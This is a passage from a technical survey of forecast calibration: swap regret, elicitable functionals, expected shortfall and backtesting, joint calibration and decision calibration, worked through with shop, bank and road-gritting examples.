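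Derr and colleagues proved that a forecast calibrated for one functional is also calibrated for a coarser one, provided that when two distributions give the coarser functional the same value, any mixture of them gives it that value too. To see why, consider the days on which the forecast leads the shop to rent, which have reported means of 80, 100 or 120. Calibration of the mean makes renting the best action for each reported mean, and the condition then makes it the best action for all these days together.

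Best actions always meet this condition, apart from possible ties. The expected loss under a mixture is the average of the expected losses under its parts, so an action that is best under each part is also best under the mixture. So no blanket change to the shop's decisions, such as not renting on any of the days when it rented, would have saved money.

Other functionals can fail the condition. Suppose a forecaster reports a calibrated mean demand of 80 on half of all days and 120 on the other half, and someone wants to know how far mean demand is from 100. The distance derived from the report is 20 every day. But across all the days with this answer, mean demand is 100, so the distance is zero. Resin and colleagues extend the inheritance result to functionals that can take several values at once, such as the most likely class when there is a tie. They state the mixture condition for the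 finer functional, but this example shows that the coarser one has to meet it, because the mean meets the condition and the distance derived from it is still not calibrated.

A coarser functional inherits calibration from a finer one, but not the reverse. If a forecaster reported a mean demand of 200 whenever the true mean was 80, the shop would still be right to rent the machine, but the reported mean would be badly miscalibrated.

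A small error in the report can change the recommended action. If the reported mean is 76 and the true mean is 74, the shop rents the machine when it should not. But the machine saves 148 and costs 150, so the shop loses only 2 a day. Derr and colleagues proved more generally that, for losses whose expected value changes at most in proportion to the functional, the avoidable loss is at most proportional to the average calibration error.

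### Calibration error as avoidable loss

The forecaster who reported 120 on quiet days and 160 on busy ones cost the shop 50 a day. Suppose the shop learns from its records that demand is at or below 120 too rarely on days when the report is 120, and at or below 160 too often on days when it is 160. The shop could then order 130 when the report is 120 and 150 when it is 160. Its costs would fall to 45 a day, the same as with the calibrated forecaster.

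The saving of 5 is the forecaster's swap regret, the amount that someone could have saved by consistently replacing each report with another. For a single reported value γ, it is

E[ℓ(γ, Y) | f(X) = γ] − min over r of E[ℓ(r, Y) | f(X) = γ].

This standard is stricter than comparing the forecaster with the best single report, because each reported value can have its own replacement. In the example, no fixed order for all days would have cost less than 50 on average, so the forecaster meets the weaker standard.

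If the loss is consistent for the functional, and only correct reports minimise its expected value, then zero swap regret for every reported value is equivalent to functional calibration. Both mean that each reported value γ is the best report for the cases that received it. Hu, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses*, define calibration error as swap regret. This gives the error a practical meaning because, as they point out, a consistent loss corresponds to what a decision-maker loses when they act on the reported value and their payoff depends only on the functional.

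Swap regret also fits into Murphy's split of the Brier score into uncertainty, miscalibration and resolution. Gneiting and Resin extend this split to other consistent losses by comparing the reports with a corrected version, in which each report becomes the true value of the functional for the cases that received it. Here the corrected reports are 130 and 150. Miscalibration is the loss that the correction removes, which is the average swap regret. Uncertainty is the loss from the best constant report, and resolution is how much the corrected reports improve on it. For the forecaster who reports 120 and 160, the split is

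50 = 50 (uncertainty) + 5 (miscalibration) − 5 (resolution).

The forecaster can tell quiet days from busy ones, which is worth 5 a day to the shop, but the shop loses all the benefit because the forecaster reports the wrong numbers.

### From the size of the error to its cost

A forecaster's reports will rarely be exactly right, so it is useful to know how much a given error costs. Let α be the distance between a report and the true value of the functional among the cases that received it. Derr and colleagues found how α relates to swap regret when the loss comes from adding up an identification function over possible reports. They make three assumptions about V(P, r), the expected value of the identification function for a report r when the outcomes have distribution P:

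- It is positive exactly when the report is too high.
- It is at most M times the distance between the report and the true value, in absolute terms.
- It is at least N times that distance.

Under these assumptions, a calibration error of α implies a swap regret of at most Mα²/2, and a swap regret of β implies a calibration error of at most √(2β/N).

Because V is the slope of the loss, moving the report from the true value to γ raises the expected loss by the area under |V(P, r)| between the two. |V(P, r)| is zero at the true value and grows at a rate between N and M per unit of distance. Over a distance of α, the area is therefore between those of two triangles, Nα²/2 and Mα²/2.

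For the mean, V(P, r) is the report minus the true mean, so M and N are both 1. If the loss is half the squared error, the swap regret is exactly α²/2. For example, if a forecaster reports 100 in cases where the outcomes average 104, correcting the report to 104 would reduce the average squared error by 16 and the average loss by 8.

For a quantile, M and N depend on the density of outcomes near it. In the example with quiet and busy days, demand is spread evenly over 100 units, so each extra unit in the order raises the probability p of meeting all demand by one percentage point. The slope of the shop's cost is 10(p − 0.9), which changes by 0.1 per unit, so M and N are both 0.1 over the range of demand. Both reports are wrong by 10 units, so the formula gives a regret of 0.1 × 10²/2 = 5, which is the saving from the correction.

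The bounds become loose when the density varies. The shop that ordered 140 instead of 108 had a calibration error of 32 and a regret of 31. Between 90 and 110, where all the demand lies, the slope of its cost changes by 0.5 per unit, which gives an upper bound of 256. Above 110, the slope stays at 1 because each further unit goes unsold. The largest N that is valid from 108 to 140 is 1/32, which gives a lower bound of 16.

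If outcomes concentrate at a single point, no finite M works. Suppose demand is exactly 100 every day and the shop has equal costs. An order of 99 costs 1 a day, and one of 99.9 costs 0.1. The regret shrinks in proportion to the error instead of its square, so for any M, a small enough error costs more than Mα²/2.

The bound in the other direction fails when hardly any outcomes lie near the quantile. Suppose demand is 50 on 51% of days and 150 on the rest. The median is 50, so a forecaster who reports 150 as the median has a calibration error of 100. But if a shop loses 1 for each unsold unit and 1 for each unit it is short, ordering 150 costs it an average of 51 a day and ordering 50 costs it 49, so the error costs only 2 a day. For quantiles, Derr and colleagues therefore require the cumulative distribution to be neither too steep nor flat near the true value.

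Their assumptions are easier to satisfy for some other functionals. One example is a ratio of two means, such as a shop's mean daily revenue divided by its mean number of customers. If γ is the reported ratio, the identification function is γ times the number of customers minus the revenue. M and N are then upper and lower limits on the number of customers, and the distribution of revenue doesn't matter.

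Forecasters also often measure a quantile's error by the gap between its actual and intended coverage. Hu and colleagues show that this gap can be a poor guide to cost. Suppose a forecaster reports the median in whole litres, and demand for milk is spread evenly between 100 and 101 litres. Any report of 100 or less then has 0% coverage and any report of 101 or more has 100%, so the coverage always misses the intended 50% by the largest possible margin. But a shop with equal costs that orders 100 litres pays an average of 0.5 a day, which is 0.25 more than it would pay with the best order, 100.5 litres. If the forecaster reported in tenths of a litre and demand varied only between two neighbouring tenths, the coverage would be just as wrong, but the avoidable cost would be a tenth as large. Earlier work that measured coverage error had to assume that outcomes don't concentrate in this way.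 Hu and colleagues avoid the assumption by measuring swap regret instead.

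## Which functionals can be calibrated

A shop that wants to know how uncertain demand is might ask for a calibrated forecast of its variance, the average squared distance between the outcome and its mean. But Jung, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed in *Moment Multicalibration for Uncertainty Estimation* that a forecaster who reports the true variance in every case can fail the calibration test. In their example, two kinds of case are equally common, and the outcome is always 0 in one kind and always 1 in the other. The true variance is 0 in every case, so the forecaster always reports 0. Calibration compares this report with the variance among all the cases that received it, which is 0.25 because half of the outcomes are 0 and half are 1.

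The discrepancy comes from the difference between the two means. When we pool several kinds of case,

variance of the pool = average variance within each kind + variance of the kinds' means.

In the example, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.25. The same thing happens with less extreme numbers. Suppose quiet and busy days are equally common, and demand has a variance of 50 every day but averages 90 on quiet days and 110 on busy days. A forecaster who reports a variance of 50 every day is always right, but the variance of demand over all days is 50 + 100 = 150.

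A calibration test is useful because failing it is evidence of an error, which it wouldn't be if correct forecasts could fail it too. Noarov and Roth therefore call a functional "sensible for calibration" if a forecaster who reports its true value in every case is calibrated whatever the mix of cases. The mean meets this condition, but the variance doesn't.

### Mixing distributions that share a value

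A level set of a functional is the set of all distributions to which it gives a particular value. The set is convex if every mixture of two distributions in it is also in it. In the previous section, a coarser functional had to have convex level sets to inherit calibration from a finer one.

The mean has convex level sets, because mixing two distributions with a mean of 100 gives another with a mean of 100. So do quantiles. If demand stays at or below 120 with probability 0.9 under each of two distributions, it does so under any mixture of them. (When two distributions have different 0.9-quantiles, the 0.9-quantile of their mixture is generally not the average of the two, but convexity concerns only distributions that share a value.)

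Noarov and Roth proved that a functional without convex level sets is never sensible for calibration. Such a functional has the same value γ for two distributions but a different value for some mixture of them. If a population contains two kinds of case in the proportions of that mixture, and their outcomes follow the two distributions, the true predictor predicts γ for every case. But the functional's value for the pooled outcomes is not γ, so even the true predictor is miscalibrated.

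The pooled outcomes of all cases with a true value of γ follow a mixture of distributions from a single level set. If the level sets are convex, this mixture also has the value γ. Convexity is enough when there are finitely many kinds of case. For infinitely many, Noarov and Roth also assume that the functional is continuous, meaning that a slight change in the distribution changes its value only slightly. Resin and colleagues avoid this assumption by requiring level sets to be closed under mixtures of any number of distributions.

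### The link to loss functions

A functional is elicitable if there is a loss function for which, under every distribution, its true value is the only report that minimizes expected loss. Kent Osband showed in a 1985 doctoral thesis that every elicitable functional has convex level sets. As with best actions in the previous section, a report that minimizes expected loss under each of two distributions also minimizes it under any mixture of them, so the functional has the same value for the mixture.

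This rules out any loss function that rewards reporting the variance. The best report would have to be 0 for an outcome certain to be 0 and for one certain to be 1, so it would also have to be 0 for the toss of a fair coin with sides marked 0 and 1, which has a variance of 0.25. Noarov and Roth note that this is why people usually estimate the mean first and then the variance around it.

*Elicitation and Identification of Properties* (Steinwart, Pasin and colleagues, 2014) proves a converse, that under certain conditions every functional with convex level sets is elicitable and has an identification function. This function averages zero exactly when the report is correct.

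The case of three outcomes shows roughly why this is true. Each distribution over three outcomes corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners are the distributions that make one outcome certain. If the functional is continuous and isn't constant over any patch of the triangle, its level sets are typically curves that separate higher values from lower ones. A curve is a convex set only if it is straight, and a straight line has an equation that is linear in the three probabilities. Any linear expression in the probabilities is the expected value of some function of the outcome, and this function is the identification function for the functional's value on that line. Adding up the identification functions over possible reports gives a loss function, as in the previous section. If the outcomes are 0, 1 and 2, the level sets of the mean are parallel lines, and those of the variance are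 arcs of parabolas.

The theorem applies to functionals that are single numbers, on distributions with bounded densities. It makes two further assumptions:

- The functional is continuous.
- Close to any distribution in the interior of the class, there are others with a higher value and others with a lower one.

Under these conditions, Noarov and Roth conclude that a functional is sensible for calibration if and only if it is elicitable. The populations considered must include every mixture of two kinds of case, because the proof that convexity is necessary relies on these mixtures. *Convex Elicitation of Continuous Properties* (Finocchiaro and Frongillo, 2018) adds that when there are finitely many outcomes, the loss function can be convex in the report. A convex loss helps algorithms because any report that no small change would improve is the best one.

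The equivalence can fail when the conditions don't hold. Derr and colleagues point out that a functional that takes finitely many values can have convex level sets without being elicitable. For example, a weather service might announce "dry" if the chance of a dry day is at least 50%, and otherwise whichever of rain and snow is more likely. If two distributions lead to the same announcement, so does any mixture of them, which makes the announcement sensible for calibration.

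But no loss function makes this rule optimal. The rule switches between "dry" and "rain", and between "dry" and "snow", at a 50% chance of a dry day, so the two forecasts in each pair would have to be equally good where it switches. Because expected losses are linear in the probabilities, "rain" and "snow" would then be equally good at every distribution with a 50% chance of a dry day. Below 50%, the choice between them could depend only on the chance of a dry day, and not on whether rain or snow was more likely. *Vector-Valued Property Elicitation* (Frongillo and Kash, 2015) also shows that convex level sets are not enough for elicitability in general.

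### Calibrated by not telling the truth

*Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* shortens the result to the statement that a functional can be multicalibrated if and only if it is elicitable. Noarov and Roth remark that a functional that isn't sensible may have no calibrated predictor. Derr and colleagues reply that a forecaster can still be calibrated for such a functional, but that being calibrated conflicts with reporting the functional's true value in each case.

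In the example with outcomes of 0 and 1, a forecaster who reports a variance of 0.25 every time is calibrated, although the true variance is always 0. A forecaster can be calibrated for any functional in the same way, by always reporting its value for the whole population.

Noarov and Roth's remark does apply if the report must also be calibrated within subgroups. Suppose each of the two kinds of case is a subgroup, and the forecaster must be calibrated in both and over the whole population. The outcome never varies within either subgroup, so the reported variance has to be 0 for every case. But the variance of all the cases pooled together is 0.25, so no predictor can pass all three checks.

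Calibrating the variance alone also gives forecasters bad incentives. A forecaster who can't tell the two kinds of case apart passes by reporting a variance of 0.25, but one who can tell them apart and correctly reports 0 for both fails. The second forecaster could nearly pass by reporting 0 for one kind and 0.001 for the other. This would make the forecasts slightly worse, but the largest error would fall from 0.25 to 0.001 because the two kinds would no longer share a report.

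### Expected shortfall

Banks face the same problem with a risk measure that regulators require. For a long time, the standard measure was value at risk, a quantile of the bank's losses. According to Noarov and Roth, the Basel Accords, a set of international banking rules, replaced it with expected shortfall in calculations of capital for market risk. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. Unlike a quantile, it depends on how large those losses are.

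Taking the worst half of outcomes keeps the arithmetic simple. Compare two investments:

| | Possible losses | Median | Mean of the worst half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Risky | 2 with probability 1/4, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal mixture | 2 with probability 1/8, 1 with probability 1/2, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1.25 |

The worst half of the risky investment's outcomes is a quarter with a loss of 2 and a quarter with no loss, so the average loss is 1. For the mixture, the worst half is an eighth with a loss of 2 and three eighths with a loss of 1, so the average loss is 1.25. If a bank holds each investment on half of all days, its true expected shortfall is 1 every day, but the expected shortfall of the pooled losses is 1.25. If the risky investment's loss were 200 instead of 2, its expected shortfall would rise to 100 while its median stayed at 0.

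We can see where the extra 0.25 comes from by treating expected shortfall as a cost. Suppose the bank pays 1 for each unit of money it sets aside in advance, and 2 for each further unit it needs to cover a loss. With a reserve of m and a loss of y, it pays

m + 2 × max(0, y − m).

Adding a unit to the reserve costs 1 and saves 2 whenever the loss exceeds the reserve, so the cheapest reserve is the median loss. Its average cost equals the mean of the worst half of losses. The cheapest reserve is 1 for the safe investment and 0 for the risky one, and each then costs 1 on average. If the bank has to hold the same reserve every day, the cheapest is 1, which costs 1.25 on average.

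Expected shortfall is therefore the lowest expected loss that a decision-maker can achieve with a particular loss function. So is the variance, which is the expected squared error of the best report, the mean. Noarov and Roth call such a quantity a Bayes risk and cite work by Embrechts and others showing that most relevant ones aren't elicitable on their own. Pooling cases that call for different actions usually raises the lowest achievable loss, because a single action has to serve them all.

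A decision-maker wants a forecast to provide the best action and the loss to expect from it. The best action minimises an expected loss, so, apart from ties, it is elicitable by definition and sensible to calibrate. The loss to expect from that action usually isn't sensible to calibrate by itself.

### Reporting two numbers together

The safe and risky investments have the same expected shortfall but different medians, so reporting both the median and the shortfall puts them in different groups. The true reports are a median of 1 and a shortfall of 1 for the safe investment, and a median of 0 and a shortfall of 1 for the risky one. Both pairs are calibrated. Reporting the mean along with the variance fixes the variance example in the same way.

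Joint calibration requires both numbers to be correct among the cases that share the same pair of reports. Jung and colleagues introduced it for the mean paired with the variance or a higher moment, such as the average cubed deviation from the mean. They observed that when the pooled cases have the same mean, a moment of this kind for the pool equals the average of the moments for the individual cases. For the variance, this follows from the formula at the start of the section, because the second term is zero when the means are equal.

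Noarov and Roth extended the idea to other pairs using conditional elicitability. One functional is elicitable conditionally on another if it is elicitable among distributions that share a value of the other. Among distributions with mean μ, the variance is the mean of (y − μ)². Among distributions with median m, the mean of the worst half is the mean of m + 2 × max(0, y − m). Both functionals are conditionally elicitable because means are elicitable.

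The same construction works for any best action and the expected loss from taking it. This addresses the previous section's problem, where the shop was right to order 100 units but expected a cost of 25 instead of 5. A jointly calibrated forecaster who reported an order of 100 would have to report a cost of 5 with it, at least on average over the days with that pair of reports. A shop with that loss function can then rely on both the order and the budget, but shops with other costs would need a different pair.

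A jointly calibrated mean and variance also give a prediction interval without assuming anything about the distribution's shape. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that an outcome falls at least t away from its mean is at most the variance divided by t². If the reported mean is 100 and the reported variance is 40, at most 40/20² = 10% of the outcomes in cases with these reports are 20 or more away from 100, so the interval from 80 to 120 contains at least 90% of them. The interval is often wider than necessary because the inequality has to hold for every distribution with that mean and variance.

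Joint calibration needs more data because it divides the cases more finely. If each number can take 21 values, there are up to 441 pairs. Joint calibration is also harder to achieve than calibrating two separate functionals. The mean must be correct in every group of cases with the same pair of reports, but those groups depend on the variance reports, and the variance can't be corrected until the means are known. Jung and colleagues alternate between correcting the two and prove that the process ends after a small number of rounds. Noarov and Roth use a similar method for other pairs, under conditions on how quickly the identification functions change. For a quantile and its expected shortfall, they require the density of outcomes to lie between two positive limits.

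### Which risk measures work alone

Expected shortfall belongs to a large family of distortion risk measures, which change the weights of different outcomes and then take the mean. For losses that can't be negative, such a measure is the area under the curve

h(P(Y > x)) for x from 0 upwards,

where h is a function that never decreases, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. If h(u) = u, the area is the ordinary mean. To get the mean of the worst half, h doubles every probability up to 1/2 and turns every larger one into 1. For the risky investment, the chance that the loss exceeds x is 1/4 for every x below 2. Doubling it gives 1/2, and the area is 2 × 1/2 = 1.

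Very few members of this family can be calibrated alone. Noarov and Roth rely on a theorem by Kou and Peng, for which Wang and Ziegel found a simpler proof. It shows that only four kinds of distortion risk measure have convex level sets:

- the mean
- the quantiles
- fixed weighted averages of the two ends of a quantile's range, when the quantile isn't unique
- fixed weighted averages of the smallest and largest possible losses

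This remains true even if losses take at most three values. Every other distortion risk measure therefore fails for some population in which the forecaster reports its true value. The theorem doesn't rule out joint calibration, which is possible for expected shortfall.

Expectiles are also useful measures outside this family, and Resin and colleagues list them among the elicitable functionals. An expectile is the point at which the average excess of outcomes above it and their average shortfall below it are in a fixed ratio. Suppose the average shortfall must be three times the average excess. The expectile of the risky investment is then 1, because the average excess over 1 is 1/4 and the average shortfall is 3/4. It is also 1 for the safe investment, where both averages are zero. For the mixture, the averages are 1/8 and 3/8, so the expectile is still 1. Unlike expected shortfall, the expectile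 has the same value for the pooled losses as for each investment, and it still depends on how large the losses are.

### Testing banks' forecasts

Statisticians in finance came to many of the same questions through backtesting, which compares a bank's risk forecasts with its later losses. Resin and colleagues note that this literature uses ideas similar to multicalibration, and they cite Nolde and Ziegel's *Elicitability and backtesting* (2016), which concerns banking regulation.

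A traditional backtest checks whether a bank's forecasting procedure is correct. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) follows Acerbi and Szekely in saying that this doesn't require an elicitable risk measure. For example, a test of expected shortfall can also use the quantile that the bank reports. But a comparative backtest, which compares two forecasting procedures to see which is better, does require an elicitable risk measure, because it needs a loss function that rewards forecasting the true value.

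The two investments show why a regulator might want both kinds of test. Suppose the bank holds the safe investment on half the days and the risky one on the rest. One forecaster knows each day's investment and reports its true median and expected shortfall. The other doesn't know, and always reports a median of 1 and a shortfall of 1.25. A regulator who checks only the reported shortfalls would fail the first forecaster and pass the second. If the regulator checks the pairs, both forecasters pass, so the regulator still can't tell from this test which one is more informative.

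Comparing them requires a loss function for the pair. If s is the reported shortfall, m the reported median and y the loss that follows, one that works for positive shortfalls is

log s + (m + 2 × max(0, y − m))/s.

For any given s, the expected value is lowest when m is the median, since the median minimises the average cost in the numerator. If that lowest average cost is c, the expected value becomes log s + c/s, which is lowest when s = c, the true expected shortfall. The forecaster who knows which investment the bank holds has an average score of 1, and the other averages about 1.22. Lower scores are better, so the comparative test ranks the better-informed forecaster higher, whereas the check on shortfalls alone would have rejected that forecaster.

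## Calibrating where decisions change

Reporting the best order and its expected cost helps only shops with one particular loss function. A forecaster whose users have different loss functions can publish the whole distribution instead, but full-distribution calibration takes far more data than most forecasters have. Zhao and colleagues proposed an intermediate approach called decision calibration. The forecaster still publishes a whole distribution, but compares it with outcomes only over groups of cases in which some user would take the same action.

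The forecaster first states which users the promise covers. Each user has a loss function ℓ, and a(q) is that user's best response to the forecast q. The predictor is decision calibrated for the set if, for every user in it, every action a and every outcome y,

P(Y = y | a(f(X)) = a) = E[f_y(X) | a(f(X)) = a],

where f_y(X) is the forecast probability of y. If a council grits its roads on 60 nights a year, and the forecasts for those nights give snow an average probability of 25%, then it has to snow on a quarter of them. It doesn't matter whether the individual forecasts among those 60 are right.

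Zhao and colleagues state the definition in terms of losses. When any user in the set follows their best-response rule, the average loss computed from the forecasts must be correct for every loss function in the set with the same actions. They show that this is equivalent to matching the frequencies if the set contains every loss function with a given number of actions. For smaller sets, matching the frequencies can be stricter.

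The following forecasts are decision calibrated for some users but not for others:

| Share of nights | Forecast (dry, rain, snow) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50%, 30%, 20% | 50%, 20%, 30% |
| 50% | 50%, 20%, 30% | 50%, 30%, 20% |

For the town council from the earlier example, gritting costs 15, or 25 if it snows, and ungritted roads cost 10 in rain and 100 in snow. The council grits after both forecasts, expecting to lose an average of 17 after the first and 18 after the second. It actually loses 18 and 17, so its overall average loss of 17.5 matches what it expected. Leaving the roads ungritted would have cost an average of 32 after the first forecast and 23 after the second, so gritting was the better choice after both.

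Suppose someone can bet on rain or snow and wins 1 for a correct bet. They bet on rain after the first forecast and on snow after the second, expecting to win 0.3 on average. They win only 0.2, and would have won 0.3 by making the opposite bet each time. The two errors cancel for the council, which does the same thing on all these nights, but not for the bettor, whose bet depends on the forecast.

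### Which rules it protects against

Take all the cases in which a user chooses action a. If the user had chosen some action b in all of them, their average loss would have been

Σ P(Y = y | a) ℓ(b, y) = Σ E[f_y(X) | a] ℓ(b, y), summing over the outcomes y.

The right side is the average loss that the forecasts predict for b. If b is the action the user took, the equation gives accurate loss estimation. It also shows that the user took the best action for the group as a whole. Action a has the lowest predicted loss under every forecast in the group, so it has the lowest predicted loss on average and, by the equation, the lowest actual average loss. No user can lower their average loss by consistently replacing one action with another.

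Under Zhao and colleagues' "no regret" guarantee, a user can't expect to do better by adopting the decision rule of another user in the set. Suppose a second town grits its roads only when the chance of snow is above 25%, and the forecasts are decision calibrated for both towns. The first town can then correctly calculate what it would lose by copying the second, because the forecast frequencies of snow are right both for the nights when the second town grits and for the nights when it doesn't. The first town's own rule has the lowest predicted loss of all rules, so copying the second can't save it money.

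The guarantee doesn't cover rules that sort the forecasts in a way that no user in the set does. Suppose the forecasts are the same as before, but what happens is different:

| Share of nights | Forecast (dry, rain, snow) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50%, 30%, 20% | 70%, 30%, 0% |
| 50% | 50%, 20%, 30% | 30%, 20%, 50% |

The averages still match, at 50% dry, 25% rain and 25% snow, so the forecasts are decision calibrated for the first council. It grits every night and loses 17.5 on average, as expected. But it never snows after the first forecast, and the council would lose 3 instead of 15 on those nights if it left the roads alone. A rule based only on the forecast could therefore cut its average loss by 6 a night. Adding the second town to the set would expose the problem, because that town grits only after the second forecast.

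### One distribution for each action

Decision calibration is closely connected to full-distribution calibration. For any one user, we can replace each forecast with the average of the forecasts that lead that user to the same action. Zhao and colleagues proved that, if the original predictor is decision calibrated for every user with K actions, the new predictor has full-distribution calibration, uses at most K different forecasts and leads that user to the same actions as before. In both tables, the council's new predictor forecasts 50% dry, 25% rain and 25% snow every night. Each user therefore gets the benefits of a small, fully calibrated predictor, though the predictor differs between users.

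The averaging hides some detail about the budget. In the first table, the council expects to lose 17 on half of the nights but loses 18, which matters if it has to set money aside night by night. Zhao and colleagues warn that their guarantees apply to averages over a population. A hospital can rely on them for its patients as a group, but it can't use them to promise any one patient a low expected loss.

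*Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) proposed a more detailed check for a given user, called utility calibration. Utility is the reverse of loss, so higher is better. The check requires predicted and actual utility to agree over every interval of predicted utility (*Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions*, 2026). For the council, it would separate the nights with an expected loss of 17 from those with an expected loss of 18, and find an error of 1 in each group.

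### When only the budget is right

Derr and colleagues use "decision calibration" for a weaker condition that requires only accurate loss estimation. When each user follows their own best responses to the forecasts, their average loss must match what the forecasts predict. Following Fröhlich and Williamson, they explain the idea through insurance. A forecaster who insured each user against their losses, at a price equal to the predicted loss, would break even in the long run.

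They dropped the requirement that one user's losses be predictable under another user's rule, because they found no convincing reason for it. But the no-regret proof relies on it, and without it a user can have an accurate estimate of their loss and still make poor decisions. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, the forecast is always 50%, and the loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). The loss is 0.25 every day, exactly as the forecast predicts, but always forecasting 20% would have reduced the average loss to 0.16.

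Errors can also cancel between forecasts. If the forecast is 30% on half the days and 70% on the other half, the predicted mean squared error is 0.21 for each half. If it then rains on 40% of the 30% days and 80% of the 70% days, the actual errors are 0.25 and 0.17, which also average 0.21.

The weaker condition is harder to meet when it must hold for more users. If the forecast were always 50%, the person with the umbrella from the first example, who loses 0.1 by carrying it on a dry day, would carry it every day. They would expect to lose 0.05 a day but actually lose 0.08. Derr and colleagues proved that, for yes-or-no outcomes, the weaker condition is equivalent to ordinary calibration if it holds for every user of this type, with a loss of q for needless protection and 1 − q for missing protection. They assume that the predictor uses finitely many forecasts.

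With more than two outcomes, the two definitions are also equivalent when the set contains every loss function with K actions. A slight change in someone's losses usually doesn't change any of their actions. The predicted loss can be right for all these slightly different users only if the predicted outcome frequencies are right for each action.

Even when the predicted loss is right in every single case, the action can be wrong. Derr and colleagues give an example with squared error, where the best report is the mean. In a version with numbers, the temperature is always 1 degree above normal on some days, and equally likely to be 1 degree above or 1 degree below on the others:

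| Temperature relative to normal | Reported mean | Reported loss | Actual loss | Loss with the true mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 above | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 above or 1 below | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The forecaster gives the wrong mean every day but always predicts the resulting loss correctly. Conversely, if a forecaster reports only a calibrated mean, the report is right, but readers can't tell from it how large the loss will be. Derr and colleagues proved that calibrating the mean together with its minimal expected loss also makes the estimate of the average loss accurate.

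### What a small tolerance buys

If calibration has to be exact, covering only users with two actions isn't much easier than calibrating the whole distribution. Derr and colleagues proved that matching the frequencies for every possible user with two actions already implies full-distribution calibration, again for predictors with finitely many forecasts.

The reason is that expected losses are linear in the probabilities, so a user with two actions divides the possible forecasts with a straight cut. For any forecast, we can find two almost identical cuts that put only that forecast on different sides. If the frequencies match for both cuts, they also match for that forecast.

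Decision calibration is easier to achieve when the forecaster allows a small error. For each action, Zhao and colleagues measure the distance between the average forecast and the outcome frequencies in the cases where the user takes that action, and weight it by the share of such cases. The sum over actions must be at most ε for every user with K actions. This guarantees that no user's estimated average loss is off by more than ε times the size of their loss function. Each action has a value equal to the square root of the sum of its squared losses over the outcomes, and the size of the loss function is the largest of these values.

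Under this tolerance, the predictor in the earlier example of repeated outcomes is close to decision calibrated if there are only a few classes, even though all of its million forecasts are badly wrong. A user with two actions takes at least one of them after a great many forecasts, and the errors in those forecasts nearly cancel. An action taken after only a few forecasts has little weight. Each user's budget is therefore nearly right. Someone who kept a record of what followed each forecast could do much better, but no straight cut could sort the forecasts as their rule would.

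Because straight cuts can divide a set of forecasts in relatively few ways, a moderate amount of data is enough to check all of them at once. With C classes and N cases, Zhao and colleagues showed that the error measured in the data is, with high probability, within about

K^(3/2) C / √N

of the true one, leaving out constants and logarithms. To keep this margin the same, a forecaster needs four times as many cases when the number of classes doubles, and eight times as many when the number of actions doubles. For full-distribution calibration, the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of classes.

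### Correcting the forecasts

Zhao and colleagues also gave a method for correcting an existing predictor:

1. Find the user with K actions for whom the average forecasts are furthest from the outcome frequencies.
2. For each of this user's actions, calculate the average gap between outcomes and forecasts.
3. Add that gap to every forecast that leads to the action, and adjust the result if it is no longer a valid distribution.
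4. Repeat until no user's total error exceeds ε.

In the first table of this section, the worst-served user with two actions bets on rain or snow. After the first forecast, rain is 10 percentage points less common than predicted and snow is 10 points more common. The correction changes the forecast to 50% dry, 20% rain and 30% snow, which matches the true frequencies. The same step corrects the second forecast, so one round is enough.

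It usually takes more rounds, because a correction can change what other users do and create new gaps for them. The process still has to end, because each round lowers the average squared error by at least an amount proportional to ε²/K and the error can't go below zero. The number of rounds is therefore at most proportional to K/ε². Because the error falls each round, the process also can't end up giving the overall frequencies every time, unless the original forecasts were no more accurate than that.

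### The search for the worst-served user

The first step is the difficult one. A forecaster can easily check a short list of users one by one, but a guarantee for every possible user with K actions involves infinitely many cuts. Gopalan and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can search them in time polynomial in the number of classes, even for users with only two actions. This holds even if the calibration error is large and the algorithm only has to find a much smaller one.

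They showed that the search is at least as hard as a well-known learning problem. In that problem, many points are each labeled plus or minus, and we want a straight cut that separates the two groups better than chance, although no cut separates them perfectly. We can turn each point into a forecast over several classes, and choose the outcomes so that class 1 is more common than predicted after the plus points and class 2 after the minus points. Anyone who finds a user for whom these forecasts are wrong then also has a cut that does better than chance. Amit Daniely had shown in 2016 that the learning problem is hard if it is hard to certify that certain random logical formulas have no solution.

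Zhao and colleagues' theorem therefore limits the data needed, but not the computing time. In practice, they replaced the sharp cuts with gradual ones and searched by gradient descent, which adjusts a cut in small steps. This search may miss the worst-served user.

Gopalan and colleagues instead required "projected smooth calibration", in which the weight of a case changes gradually with the forecast, so a forecast just above a threshold counts almost the same as one just below it. For every subset of the classes, such as the animals, the predicted probability that the outcome is in that subset must then be close to that of some perfectly calibrated predictor. An algorithm can check this for k classes and an error of α in time k^(O(1/α)), which is polynomial in k for a fixed α but grows quickly as α shrinks. They also proved that, under similar assumptions, no algorithm can run in time polynomial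 in both k and 1/α.

One can also smooth the users' behaviour. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the probability that a user takes an action proportional to e^(−β × predicted loss), where a larger β makes the user more likely to choose the best action. Economists call this a quantal response. If β is 0.5 and the council expects to lose 17 by gritting and 23 by not gritting, it grits with 95% probability. Its expected loss rises from 17 to about 17.3 because it sometimes takes the worse action, but a small change in the forecast can change its behaviour only slightly.

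Tang and colleagues wanted to cover losses that are not linear in the outcome, such as those of an investor for whom one large loss is worse than several small ones. A forecaster can handle these by predicting the averages of several functions of the outcome, such as an investment's return and its square. But this may require many functions, or even infinitely many. If there are m functions and users always take the best action, any test of decision calibration needs at least on the order of √m cases. If their responses are quantal instead, the number of cases needed to test and correct a predictor depends only on the number of actions and the permitted error.

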